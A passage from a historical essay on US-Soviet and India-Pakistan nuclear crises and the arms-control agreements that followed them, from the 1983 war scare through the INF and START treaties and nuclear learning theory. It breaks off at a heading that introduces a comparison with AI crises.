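| Date | What Reagan did or learned |
|---|---|
| 8 March 1983 | In the "evil empire" speech, also called for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons |
| 10 October 1983 | Wrote in his diary about *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war |
| Early November 1983 | Received no word of Able Archer in his daily intelligence brief during the exercise |
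| 18 November 1983 | Wrote that Washington should reassure Moscow |
| 16 January 1984 | Called for dialogue |
| June 1984 | Read a CIA memorandum on the war scare and called the events "really scary" |

*The Day After* shows Soviet nuclear weapons destroying Lawrence, Kansas. Reagan saw it before the public did and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". According to The New World's *Dr Strangelove Will See You Now*, he added that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". He could have written that remark about deterrence at any time in his presidency, and the film did not make him doubt his policy of strength.

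That autumn the Pentagon also briefed Reagan on its plan for fighting a nuclear war. In his memoirs, he wrote that a president might have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen, and asked, "How could anyone apply reason at a time like that?"

Reagan's diary entry of 18 November is the best evidence for Fischer's argument. He had talked to George Shultz, his secretary of state, about setting up a small group of experts on the Soviet Union to help open channels to Moscow. He thought the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them it had no intention of attacking, without being soft on them. He wrote this a week after Able Archer ended and two months before the speech.

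However, Reagan was probably not reacting to the exercise itself. His intelligence agencies had noticed little, and the British assessment of the Soviet reaction dates from the following March. He may have heard more general reports of Soviet fears, because Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, remembered discussing these with him throughout 1983. Reagan's alarm about Able Archer came in June 1984, five months after the speech, so it can't explain it. He was still undecided about the Soviet leaders, and at about this time he asked his ambassador in Moscow whether they really feared the United States or whether "all the huffing and puffing" was propaganda.

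McFarlane supported the other view in a conversation recorded in December 1988. He said that Reagan had long intended to focus on strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second, and that the January speech was "a natural step" in this plan. He said that neither Gordievsky's reports nor the Soviet talk of war had caused it. According to McFarlane, Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid in ways he should ignore or pretending to be afraid to influence him.

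McFarlane gave this account five years after the events, and officials often remember policy as more planned than it was. It conflicts with Reagan's diary, in which he wanted to do something about Soviet paranoia rather than ignore it. The speech also came a year before the second term began, which fits the account poorly. The approaching election might explain the timing better than either fear or a long-term plan.

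Still, McFarlane was right that Reagan had not started from nothing. The talks on long-range weapons had begun in 1982, and Reagan had called for abolishing nuclear weapons in the same speech in which he condemned the Soviet Union. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, also gave Reagan a reason to think the build-up was working. In January 1984 he wrote that Soviet leaders were not very worried about war in the near future but were very nervous about a decisive shift in military power over the next five to ten years, which might make them willing to bargain.

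Fischer is right that Reagan was worried about nuclear war in late 1983 and that his tone changed soon afterwards. But "reversal" is too strong, because he kept SDI, the missiles in Europe and the higher military budget. This worry probably affected when he approached Moscow and how he spoke to it, but he believed both before and after that autumn that strength would make the Soviets negotiate.

### The return to Geneva

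Reagan's speech did not bring the Soviet delegation back. Andropov died in February 1984, and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, was old and unwell. The advisory board believed that Soviet forces had been preparing for war that summer and that the war scare did not end until autumn. In July, the two governments agreed to improve the hotline, but they reached no larger agreement on nuclear dangers that year.

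In January 1985, after Reagan had won a second term, Shultz met Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, in Geneva. Gromyko told him that the threat from SDI was "clear almost to the point of being primitive". The two men agreed on new talks covering long-range weapons, medium-range missiles and defences in space. The Soviet Union returned to negotiations even though the American missiles that had prompted its walkout were still arriving in Europe. It had failed to stop the deployment, and it could not limit SDI by staying away.

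Formal negotiations resumed in March 1985, sixteen months after Able Archer. Chernenko died that month, and Mikhail Gorbachev inherited talks that Chernenko's government had agreed to hold. Reagan could take the Soviet return to negotiations as proof that building up first had worked. But the build-up had also interrupted talks for more than a year, and the missiles it brought to Europe were among the weapons the two sides agreed to destroy in the INF Treaty of 1987.

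## Gorbachev and the treaties of 1987 to 1991

When Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed no new limit on nuclear weapons since SALT II. By the end of 1991 they had abolished a class of missile, agreed to cut their long-range forces and promised to withdraw thousands of short-range weapons. Any explanation of these agreements has to account for Gorbachev's choices, because he accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders had refused, including foreign inspectors and larger cuts on his own side.

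Gorbachev first met Reagan in Geneva in November 1985. They agreed on little except a statement that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Reagan's adviser on negotiating with the Soviets thought this was a major reversal of Soviet policy, but according to Zubok in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, the Politburo had agreed on the point since the 1970s. Gorbachev also learned at the meeting that Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

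### The generals' plan and the Stockholm accord

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. The United States and the Soviet Union would begin by halving their long-range weapons and removing their medium-range missiles from Europe. Britain, France and China would join later.

Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* traces the Soviet plan for nuclear abolition to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, whose officers were drafting it in secret by the spring of 1985. They expected Washington to refuse, but if it accepted, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in conventional forces in Europe. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than the officers did. His spokesman later wrote that adopting it let him "trap" the military into supporting deep cuts.

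Many American officials dismissed the plan as propaganda, but Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". Almost all of America's allies opposed abolition, and Reagan's reply in February dealt only with medium-range missiles.

The Soviet Union made its first important concession in a different negotiation, a 35-country conference that had been meeting in Stockholm since January 1984 to agree on rules for military exercises in Europe. A meeting in Madrid had called for the conference in September 1983, before Able Archer, so it was not a response to that exercise. For eighteen months the delegates argued over whether to adopt general declarations, as Moscow wanted, or practical measures. In late summer 1986 the Soviet Union indicated that it would accept on-site inspection, and the conference reached agreement on 22 September. The document is dated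 19 September because the delegates had stopped the conference clock to meet their deadline.

The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* required governments to give 42 days' notice of any military activity involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers if more than 17,000 troops took part. Any of the 35 countries could request an inspection from the ground or the air, which the host could not refuse. In testimony printed in the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), the chief American negotiator, Robert Barry, called this the first East-West accord in which Moscow accepted inspection of military activities on its own territory. The West had wanted inspectors to fly in aircraft from neutral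 countries, but they had to use the host's.

These rules would have helped only partly in 1983. NATO would probably have had to announce the airlift of American troops that autumn, but not the Able Archer exercise, because the rules covered only troops in the field.

### Reykjavik and the untied package

In September 1986 Gorbachev asked Reagan for a quick meeting "in Iceland or in London". The Americans thought they were going to Reykjavik to prepare for a later summit. The State Department hoped at best for a compromise between 5,500 and 6,400 ballistic missile warheads, according to a briefing published in *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006). Gorbachev had told his staff to prepare a position with "breakthrough potential".

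On 11 and 12 October Gorbachev offered to halve long-range weapons, including the heavy Soviet missiles that most worried Washington, and to remove medium-range missiles from Europe. He also stopped asking the Americans to count British and French weapons. He and Reagan went on to discuss abolishing nuclear weapons within ten years. Gorbachev would agree only if the United States kept its work on SDI, Reagan's missile shield, in the laboratory. Reagan refused but offered to share the technology. Gorbachev did not believe him, saying that the Americans would not even share milking machines, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

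Zubok thinks that Gorbachev would have reached an agreement if he had asked only for talks on medium-range missiles. Instead, he tied medium-range missiles, long-range weapons and missile defence together, so the dispute over SDI blocked everything else. Two weeks later the Politburo discussed allowing SDI tests in the air and on the ground, though not in space. By then the American government was retreating from abolition. The Joint Chiefs warned that giving up ballistic missiles would require large increases in conventional spending, and the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, was about to weaken Reagan.

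On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a memorandum arguing for separating the package. His reasons were mainly political. Reagan had less than two years left in office, the right wing of his party was strong, and the Iran-Contra scandal had damaged him, so Moscow needed a dramatic offer to get any agreement from him. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing after an 18-month pause, and a new initiative would limit the damage to its reputation in Europe. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), Yakovlev did not base his case on Soviet security.

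The Politburo agreed the next day. Yegor Ligachev, later a critic of the treaty, said that cutting medium-range missiles at once would not weaken Soviet defences and that Moscow "would win a lot in public opinion". Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February.

### The INF Treaty

Shultz came to Moscow in April 1987 to settle the terms. He wanted the treaty to cover shorter-range missiles too, particularly the new Soviet Oka. The Soviet government gave the Oka's range as 400 km, below the treaty's lower limit of 500 km, but Gorbachev agreed to include it. Marshal Akhromeyev, who would normally have attended, was asked to join the meeting only after Gorbachev had made the concession. Akhromeyev and the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, had both opposed it, and Sokolov called it a "state crime".

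The officers' case was weaker than they admitted. A paper prepared for a Soviet committee that October put the range of a modified Oka at up to 600 km and suggested not telling the Americans.

On 28 May 1987 Mathias Rust, a young West German, flew a small aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with Dmitry Yazov, who had no expertise in arms control. More than 150 officers lost their posts, and by the end of 1988 Gorbachev had changed almost the whole high command. Unlike Kennedy in 1963, he did not need his generals' support to win a vote and could overrule them, although he had assured them after Reykjavik that he would not touch the defence budget.

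Resistance in the West was milder. Margaret Thatcher doubted that NATO should give up the shorter-range missiles, while the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, favoured doing so. West Germany also owned 1960s-era Pershing missiles that would carry American warheads in a war. The United States would not negotiate about an ally's weapons, so Kohl announced in August that he would scrap the Pershings once the superpowers had destroyed their own missiles.

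Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, 2,692 in total.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-range missiles destroyed | 677 | 889 |
| Shorter-range missiles destroyed | 169 | 957 |
| Total | 846 | 1,846 |
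| Inspections carried out on the other side, 1988 to 2001 | 851 | 540 |

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors first visited every declared site to check the numbers each side had given. American teams made 114 of these visits in the first 60 days, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After that, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001), each side could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year, later falling to ten, and keep up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. These plants were at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

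Khrushchev refused to admit any inspectors in 1963, but by the spring of 1987 Gorbachev was offering inspections at any time and place. The American government would not accept such inspections at its own sites. The final INF Treaty limited short-notice visits to places on an agreed list.

That September, while negotiators were finishing the treaty, the two governments also agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centers exchange routine notices, such as warnings of missile launches, and the hotline is reserved for the leaders. The agreement limited no weapons and had little effect on the missile negotiations, but it gave the governments a permanent channel for the kind of notice they had promised each other in 1971.

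### Why Gorbachev conceded so much

Gorbachev had made his career in an agricultural region and had little to do with nuclear weapons until about 1980. He later described a training exercise in which officers told him that missiles were approaching and asked for a decision. He refused to press the button "even for training purposes". Zubok thinks Gorbachev's inexperience with nuclear weapons helped him, because he had invested little in the arms race and was free to question it.

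One explanation for his concessions is his doctrine of "new thinking", which held that security had to be mutual and that no country could make itself secure by building more weapons. Some of these ideas had circulated among Soviet officials and scientists since the early 1980s, helped by their contacts with Western disarmament campaigners. Matthew Evangelista, whom Zubok quotes, credits this international movement with the idea for the Soviet pause in nuclear testing that began in July 1985, and with keeping the pause going until February 1987 although the United States kept testing. The physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev also told Gorbachev that SDI was unlikely to work. Their advice helps to explain why he could stop insisting on limits to it in 1987.

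Some of the change in the Soviet approach had begun earlier, in the General Staff. Soviet war plans assumed that troops would advance 150 km a day across Europe. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that on a nuclear battlefield they would advance less than 50 km a day, and that most would die of radiation. Savranskaya and Blanton write that the tension from 1979 to 1983 kept this analysis inside the General Staff until Gorbachev came to power. If they are right, the crises of those years delayed the new Soviet approach.

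The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth give more weight to economics. They argue that the Soviet Union was falling behind the West and could no longer afford the rivalry, and that new ideas won support because the old policy was failing. Gorbachev made a similar point before Reykjavik, when he warned his colleagues that a new round of the arms race would be one that "we will lose", because "we are at the limit of our capabilities". Zubok replies that the budget came under serious pressure only by the end of 1988, a year after the INF Treaty, and that reform mattered more. But Gorbachev was worried about future costs, so the late date does not disprove the economic case. Economic decline explains well why he wanted to end the arms race, but less well why he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons or gave up the Oka, a new missile that was expensive to destroy.

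Reagan's supporters credit American pressure for the treaty. Its terms on medium-range missiles were close to Reagan's 1981 offer to cancel the American deployment if Moscow scrapped its own missiles. Gorbachev called the Pershing II missiles deployed in West Germany "a gun pressed to our temple", and removing them was his main gain from the treaty. The evidence that SDI influenced him is weaker. Soviet designers believed they could counter it for about a tenth of what it would cost the Americans, and in March 1986 Gorbachev suggested to the Politburo that "we should just stop being afraid" of it. Andropov and Chernenko had faced the same missiles and SDI programme without offering such terms. Dobrynin wrote that Reagan's belligerence had backfired by making Moscow harden its position.

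Janice Gross Stein, a political scientist, argued in 1994 that Gorbachev learned from Soviet specialists, from foreign leaders and by trial and error. This fits the changes in his behaviour between 1985 and 1987, when neither the economy nor American policy changed very much. At Reykjavik, for example, he insisted on the whole package, but four months later, having seen it fail, he gave it up. In March 1987 Thatcher told him that Soviet forces in Europe, and the memory of the invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia, frightened Western Europeans, and he repeated her point several times to the Politburo.

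The change of leader seems to have mattered most. Economic trouble gave Gorbachev a reason to end the arms race, and the American Pershing missiles gave him something to trade for, but his predecessors had the same reasons and still insisted on equal cuts and refused to let in inspectors. His beliefs and what he learned in office best explain why he gave up both positions.

### What Chernobyl changed

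On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later said that the disaster "tore the blindfold from our eyes". According to Robert English, a historian of new thinking whom Zubok cites, Chernobyl was an argument against the secrecy and military build-up that the Soviet government had used the Second World War to justify.

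The Politburo's own discussions of Chernobyl were mostly about reactors. According to notes taken by Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy assistant, Gorbachev told his colleagues on 5 June that they were "responsible to the entire world" for dealing with the consequences (Chernyaev 1986, *CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 5, 1986*). On 3 July, members argued about who had approved a dangerous design and why nobody had acted on earlier accidents (*Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl*, 1986). Sokolov, the defence minister, said that Chernobyl was "like a weapon of mass destruction", and Gorbachev called it "an extraordinary event close to the use of a weapon of mass destruction". Nobody in the notes went on to discuss arms talks.

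When Nixon visited Moscow, Gorbachev told him that an arms race gave the stronger country nothing, because the weaker one could explode its weapons on its own territory and slowly kill its enemy as well as itself. Fallout from Chernobyl had just crossed much of Europe, which made the idea easier to imagine.

Gorbachev had paused nuclear testing and proposed abolishing nuclear weapons before the Chernobyl accident, so it cannot have given him the idea of disarmament, but it may have made him readier to accept inspection. In July he told the Politburo that openness about Chernobyl "would be a great victory for us", and within about two months his negotiators in Stockholm accepted foreign inspectors. But he had exempted "specifically" military matters from that openness, and Akhromeyev and other officers still resisted inspections. The timing suggests that Chernobyl had some influence on the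 Stockholm accord, but the notes do not prove it.

The accident led more directly to two conventions on nuclear accidents, which governments adopted at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. One requires a country to give prompt warning of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other provides for emergency help. The Soviet government had said nothing publicly about Chernobyl until Swedish monitors detected the fallout, which made the purpose of the warning rule clear. Like the hotline, the conventions responded closely to what had gone wrong but did not reduce any country's weapons.

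### The treaty of July 1991 and the coup in August

Gorbachev had hoped to sign START, the treaty on long-range weapons, before Reagan left office in January 1989. In October 1987 the two sides were still arguing over separate limits for different kinds of weapon and over how long each would promise to stay in the ABM Treaty. Moscow wanted ten years. They signed START I on 31 July 1991, nine years after the talks began. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times (1992) put the real totals at about 8,500 each, because the treaty counted many bombers as carrying fewer weapons than they could.

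On 19 August, less than three weeks later, a group of senior Soviet officials tried to seize power and held Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. The plotters included Yazov, the defence minister Gorbachev had chosen after Rust's flight. The attempt collapsed within three days, but it raised the question of who would control the Soviet arsenal if the country broke up.

The danger was greatest with short-range, or tactical, weapons such as artillery shells. There were thousands of them, and START did not cover them. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. He challenged Moscow to do the same. US allies learned of the plan only at the last minute. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives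 1991-1992*, describes Gorbachev's first response on the telephone as positive but somewhat cautious. On 5 October Gorbachev called Bush back with matching cuts. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced further steps the following January.

Proposals to cut tactical nuclear weapons predated the August 1991 coup attempt. In July 1987, Gorbachev had called for removing all of them from Europe. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had obtained a study that recommended eliminating nuclear artillery, which was expensive, unreliable and largely obsolete. According to NTI, a nuclear security organisation, Paul Wolfowitz's policy staff at the Pentagon strongly opposed eliminating it. The coup attempt convinced Bush that instability in the Soviet Union was a serious danger, and he overrode the objections.

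Bush also acted because the Soviet threat had shrunk. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* reported that he and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, discussed how to take advantage of a Soviet Union too troubled to threaten its neighbours. The reduced threat alone might have led to the same cuts within a few years, but it does not easily explain why he made them five weeks after the coup. The cuts are therefore the clearest case from these years of leaders acting quickly because of a scare.

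### Why the withdrawals took weeks

| | START I | Withdrawals of 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Long-range missiles and bombers | Mostly short-range weapons |
| Time to agree | Nine years from the start of talks | 37 days from the coup's collapse to Bush's speech, then 8 to Gorbachev's answer |
| Form | Treaty, with Senate approval | Public promises |
| Checks | Inspections and exchanges of data | None |
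| Took effect | December 1994 | As each government carried out its promises |

Each government decided for itself what to give up, so the two sides did not have to agree on equal numbers, definitions or treaty wording. Bush also did not need the votes of 67 senators. He was giving up weapons that his military largely no longer wanted, while START limited the forces both countries relied on for deterrence.

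Bush and Gorbachev could also do without inspection more easily in this case, because the main fear in the autumn of 1991 was that Soviet weapons would be lost, stolen or seized. The Soviet government shared that fear, so it had its own reason to bring the weapons back under guard. With long-range missiles, a government might gain an advantage by hiding some, and Washington and Moscow had spent years working out how to detect that. Inspection would have been difficult anyway, because artillery shells are small and the same guns can fire both nuclear and ordinary ones.

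The comparison makes treaties look slower than they need to be. The START talks lost sixteen months after the Soviet walkout of 1983, then stalled for years over SDI. Two governments as hostile as those of 1983 would also not have taken such steps on trust. By 1991 American and Soviet inspectors had been visiting each other's missile bases for three years, and both governments had a continuing reason to keep their word.

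Without inspections, Washington could not be sure what Moscow had done. The CIA estimated in November 1991 that Gorbachev's pledges covered almost three quarters of Soviet tactical warheads, according to an extract published by the Center for History and New Media. It doubted that he could carry them out without American help. Congress was already working to provide that help, and on 12 December Bush signed a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The Soviet Union dissolved that month, leaving 3,429 long-range warheads outside Russia, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016).

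The Soviet break-up also delayed START I's entry into force until December 1994, because Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had to join the treaty alongside Russia and agree to give up the nuclear weapons on their soil. By then, according to Koch's figures, the American stockpile had halved in four years.

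## What leaders and governments learned from nuclear crises

Gorbachev insisted on a package deal at Reykjavik, saw it fail and dropped that demand four months later. Political scientists would call this nuclear learning, a change in leaders' or governments' beliefs about nuclear weapons that comes from experience, including crises. Learning might explain why some agreements came years after the nearest crisis, because leaders can keep a belief after the fear that produced it has faded.

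### Nye's theory

Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, applied the idea to the superpowers in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987). In simple learning, a government finds new means to the same goals, while in complex learning it changes the goals. Moving missiles from silos to submarines because the silos have become vulnerable is simple learning. If a government decides that it cannot be safe unless its rival feels safe too, that is complex learning, because its goal has changed.

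Nye argued that the two governments had learned different amounts in five areas of nuclear policy. He returned to the subject in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011), and most of the examples below come from these two articles.

| Area | Example | Where the lesson came from |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | Khrushchev became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons" | The facts he learned on becoming party leader in 1953 |
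| Control of weapons | The two navies agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent dangerous incidents at sea | Accidents and near misses |
| Proliferation | Both governments stopped expecting nuclear exports to remain purely peaceful | Experience with exports |
| Arms race stability | Both accepted limits on missile defences in 1972 | The cost and risk of building more |
| Force structure | The US Air Force decided that rail-mobile missiles might be safe enough in their garrisons | Watching how the Soviet Union based its SS-24 missiles |

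Only the lesson about control came largely from dangerous incidents. Khrushchev sent nuclear weapons to Cuba even though he had understood for nine years what they could do. He may have learned in October 1962 how easily a confrontation could get out of hand.

Nye calls learning "lumpy" because large organisations often learn from major events, and he gives the Cuban missile crisis as a leading example. He also describes a slower kind of learning, in which two rivals that expect to keep dealing with each other find that cooperation benefits them, and one agreement makes the next easier.

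According to Nye, the American and Soviet governments reached many of the same conclusions separately, and these did not lead to formal cooperation for more than two decades. Separate learning does less to prevent war than shared learning. A government that no longer believes it can win a nuclear war will still prepare for an attack if it does not know that its rival believes the same. In 1984 Reagan knew that he did not intend to attack the Soviet Union, but could not tell whether Soviet leaders really feared that he would.

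### How to recognise learning

Learning is hard to distinguish from adaptation to new circumstances. If any leader would have responded in the same way, one leader's beliefs add nothing to the explanation. *Learning and foreign policy* (Levy 1994), a review of the research, raises this problem about theories in which leaders simply update their estimates as evidence arrives. When the Soviet Union accepted a missile freeze in 1972, for example, its leaders may have changed their minds about arms limits, but rough parity with the United States could explain the decision on its own. Simple learning is especially easy to confuse with adaptation because in both a government changes its methods but keeps its goals.

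A policy can also change because a new leader takes over, without anyone having to change their mind. Khrushchev's successors, for example, built up the forces he had cut. Stein's *Political learning by doing* considers the same explanation for Gorbachev and finds that generational change alone does not explain why Soviet policy took the direction it did.

It is also unclear who learns. Nye writes that different parts of a government learn different lessons at different speeds. In 1957 General LeMay, then commander of the American nuclear bombers, told the deputy head of a civilian review that he would strike first if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack. When the deputy objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied, "It's my policy." Soviet officers also disagreed with one another. In 1965 General Talensky wrote that nuclear war could no longer serve any political purpose,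 while Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that ruling out victory would lead to "moral disarmament".

Levy counts an organisation as learning when its members act on a lesson to improve its routines, but people often have reasons not to do so. He cites Lloyd Etheredge, who found that the American government did not learn from the failed Bay of Pigs landing in 1961 partly because "subordinates were at personal risk if they told the truth".

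Contact with an adversary can spread knowledge inside a government. Early in the SALT talks, Soviet officers complained that the Americans were discussing sensitive military information in front of the civilians in the Soviet delegation. According to Nye, these discussions improved communication on the Soviet side.

Leaders can also learn the wrong lessons. Levy notes that they often rely on the past more than the evidence justifies. During the Cuban crisis, for example, Kennedy invoked the lesson of Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938. A mistaken lesson can change policy as much as a sound one, so a government that learned something from a crisis did not necessarily become more peaceful.

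Michael Cohen, another political scientist, argues more narrowly that individual leaders grow cautious after they have felt close to nuclear war. If he is right, leaders will learn little from a crisis that does not frighten them, and the caution may disappear when they leave office.

### Two lessons from Cuba

After the Cuban crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted faster communication, and their governments set up the hotline within a year. Khrushchev then behaved much as Cohen's theory predicts. He had issued an ultimatum over Berlin in 1958 and put missiles in Cuba in 1962, but he started no comparable confrontation in the two years before his colleagues removed him.

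*Back from the Brink* (Weil 2011), an undergraduate thesis, tests whether Khrushchev's beliefs had really changed. It classifies his policy towards the United States in each year from 1955 to 1963 as coercive or accommodating, then compares learning with three other explanations: the balance of nuclear forces, the quarrel with China and domestic politics. Weil concludes that leaders are most likely to learn after a major "formative event", in this case the Cuban crisis.

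The conclusion is plausible, but Weil had only one full year after the crisis to examine. Weil also concedes that a more accommodating policy may reflect adaptation rather than new beliefs. Khrushchev had just tried to coerce a stronger opponent and failed, which would have given even a leader who felt no fear a reason to stop.

The two governments drew different lessons about military strength. Doğan, in *Explaining the Long Peace*, summarises the political scientist Steven Weber's argument that the crisis was the critical moment for American learning. The Soviet Union had challenged the United States although it had far fewer nuclear weapons, and Washington had been afraid to use its superiority. American leaders concluded that a lead in nuclear weapons gave them little usable power. They looked for a more stable relationship with Moscow and for war plans that included non-nuclear options.

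This describes Kennedy's civilian advisers better than it describes the country. Six months after the crisis, the Joint Chiefs were still arguing for nuclear superiority. Many Americans outside the government still wanted it too. Nye notes that in 1976 the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned for a stronger defence, warned of American weakness when the country had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

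Doğan reports that the crisis did not change the main Soviet strategic reasoning. Soviet leaders recognised that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but still believed that the stronger side would win it. They therefore had good reason to make sure their country was never the weaker side again.

The evidence for this Soviet lesson is mostly indirect. *Realism, detente, and nuclear weapons* (1990) cites 1983 articles in which Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, called the balance of the early 1960s unacceptable. He believed that as late as 1963 the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union with a first strike, and he wanted Moscow never to lose the equality it had since gained. However, he had reason at the time to defend military spending. Soviet leaders had made a similar point earlier, claiming in scores of speeches between 1967 and the mid-1970s that growing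 Soviet strength had made American policy more realistic.

These statements do not show that the crisis caused the Soviet build-up. A superpower so far behind its rival would probably have tried to catch up anyway, and Ogarkov was complaining about the balance of forces rather than about Cuba. The crisis more likely strengthened the case for spending.

The American and Soviet governments later disagreed about what détente was for, and both were disappointed by it. *Realism, detente, and nuclear weapons* argues that détente was limited and could not last partly because American and Soviet leaders had adjusted differently to the nuclear balance. Soviet leaders called the Basic Principles of 1972 the most important achievement of the period because they thought the document recognised them as equals. American leaders cared more about the ABM Treaty and the SALT talks, and expected the Soviet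 Union to stop building weapons that threatened American missiles.

They had still signed agreements, which shows that two governments can do so without having learned the same lessons, though they may later disagree about what they agreed to.

### India and Pakistan

Other countries could learn from the superpowers without having a crisis of their own. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Nuclear Learning*, China rejected the American and Soviet model early and chose to build only a minimal deterrent, and India had a similar instinct. India and Pakistan have since had several crises, so they are a good test of the theory outside the Cold War.

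In the winter of 1986–87, India held a very large army exercise, called Brasstacks, near the Pakistani border. Pakistan feared it was cover for an invasion and moved its own forces, and India sent more troops in response. The two governments negotiated a withdrawal early in 1987. On 31 December 1988 they signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, which requires them to exchange lists of the facilities every January.

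In December 1985, before the Brasstacks crisis, Indian prime minister Rajiv Gandhi and Pakistan's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, agreed orally not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Zia died in an air crash in August 1988, and Gandhi signed the agreement that December with Benazir Bhutto, who had become Pakistan's prime minister earlier that month. Brasstacks may have made the agreement seem more useful, but the change of leader in Pakistan better explains why it was signed then.

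India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Salik (2015) finds that Pakistan began to deal with the problems of managing a working arsenal only after those tests, and concludes that even a politically unstable state with weak institutions can learn to manage nuclear weapons if it makes the effort. This was simple learning, and it did not make Pakistan cautious. In February 1999 the two governments promised in Lahore to warn each other of ballistic missile tests and nuclear accidents. Within months Pakistani troops had crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil, in Kashmir, and the two countries fought a limited war.

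S. Paul Kapur, a political scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that nuclear weapons encouraged this behaviour. They protected Pakistan from full-scale Indian retaliation and drew international attention to its dispute with India, so Pakistan took more risks and India responded forcefully. In his account, the lessons Pakistan learned from having nuclear weapons made war more likely.

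On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and massed its army on the border, Pakistan did the same, and the standoff lasted until October 2002. Three years later the two governments signed an agreement to give each other notice of ballistic missile tests. In February 2007, three days after bombs killed dozens of people on a train from India to Pakistan, they signed another on reporting accidents involving nuclear weapons.

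Both agreements carried out promises made at Lahore, so the ideas predated the standoff. The standoff may have changed Pervez Musharraf's thinking. He had commanded Pakistan's army at Kargil and was president during the standoff, and he later pursued talks with India, as Cohen's theory would predict. But he was also under strong American pressure to act against militants after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it is hard to separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of fear of war.

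Like the early US-Soviet agreements, these reduce the risk of misunderstanding but do not limit weapons. Khan (2015), in *South Asia*, describes a "plethora" of new delivery systems in the region and rising production of material for bombs. The agreements require notice of missile tests, but not of cruise missile tests. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and did not publicly admit it for two days.

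After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir in April 2025, India suspended its treaty with Pakistan on sharing the waters of the Indus river system. On 7 May it struck targets in Pakistan, and the two countries fought with missiles, drones and aircraft until a ceasefire on 10 May. The ceasefire included no new agreement on nuclear risks.

Both governments claimed success, and each seems to have concluded that it needed stronger conventional forces. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India would not give in to nuclear blackmail, and in August Pakistan announced a new army rocket command. Officials on both sides insisted that the fighting had stayed conventional. If their leaders believed this, they had not felt close to nuclear war, and Cohen's theory gives little reason to expect them to be more cautious next time.

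## Why nuclear crises produced agreements and whether AI crises would

India and Pakistan ended their May 2025 fighting without a new agreement on nuclear risks, and most US-Soviet crises ended the same way. The superpowers had five serious crises between 1961 and 1983: Berlin in 1961, Cuba in 1962, the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and the war scare of 1983. Only the Cuban crisis helped produce an agreement within a year.

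The United States and the Soviet Union concluded nine main agreements from 1963 to 1991, counting their matching withdrawals of short-range weapons in 1991 as one. Scares clearly hastened two of them, the hotline and the withdrawals, and helped bring about a third, the Limited Test Ban Treaty. No crisis explains the other six, although China's first bomb made the Non-Proliferation Treaty seem more urgent. The Cuban missile crisis may have influenced some leaders for years afterwards, but that is hard to prove.

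### Six conditions

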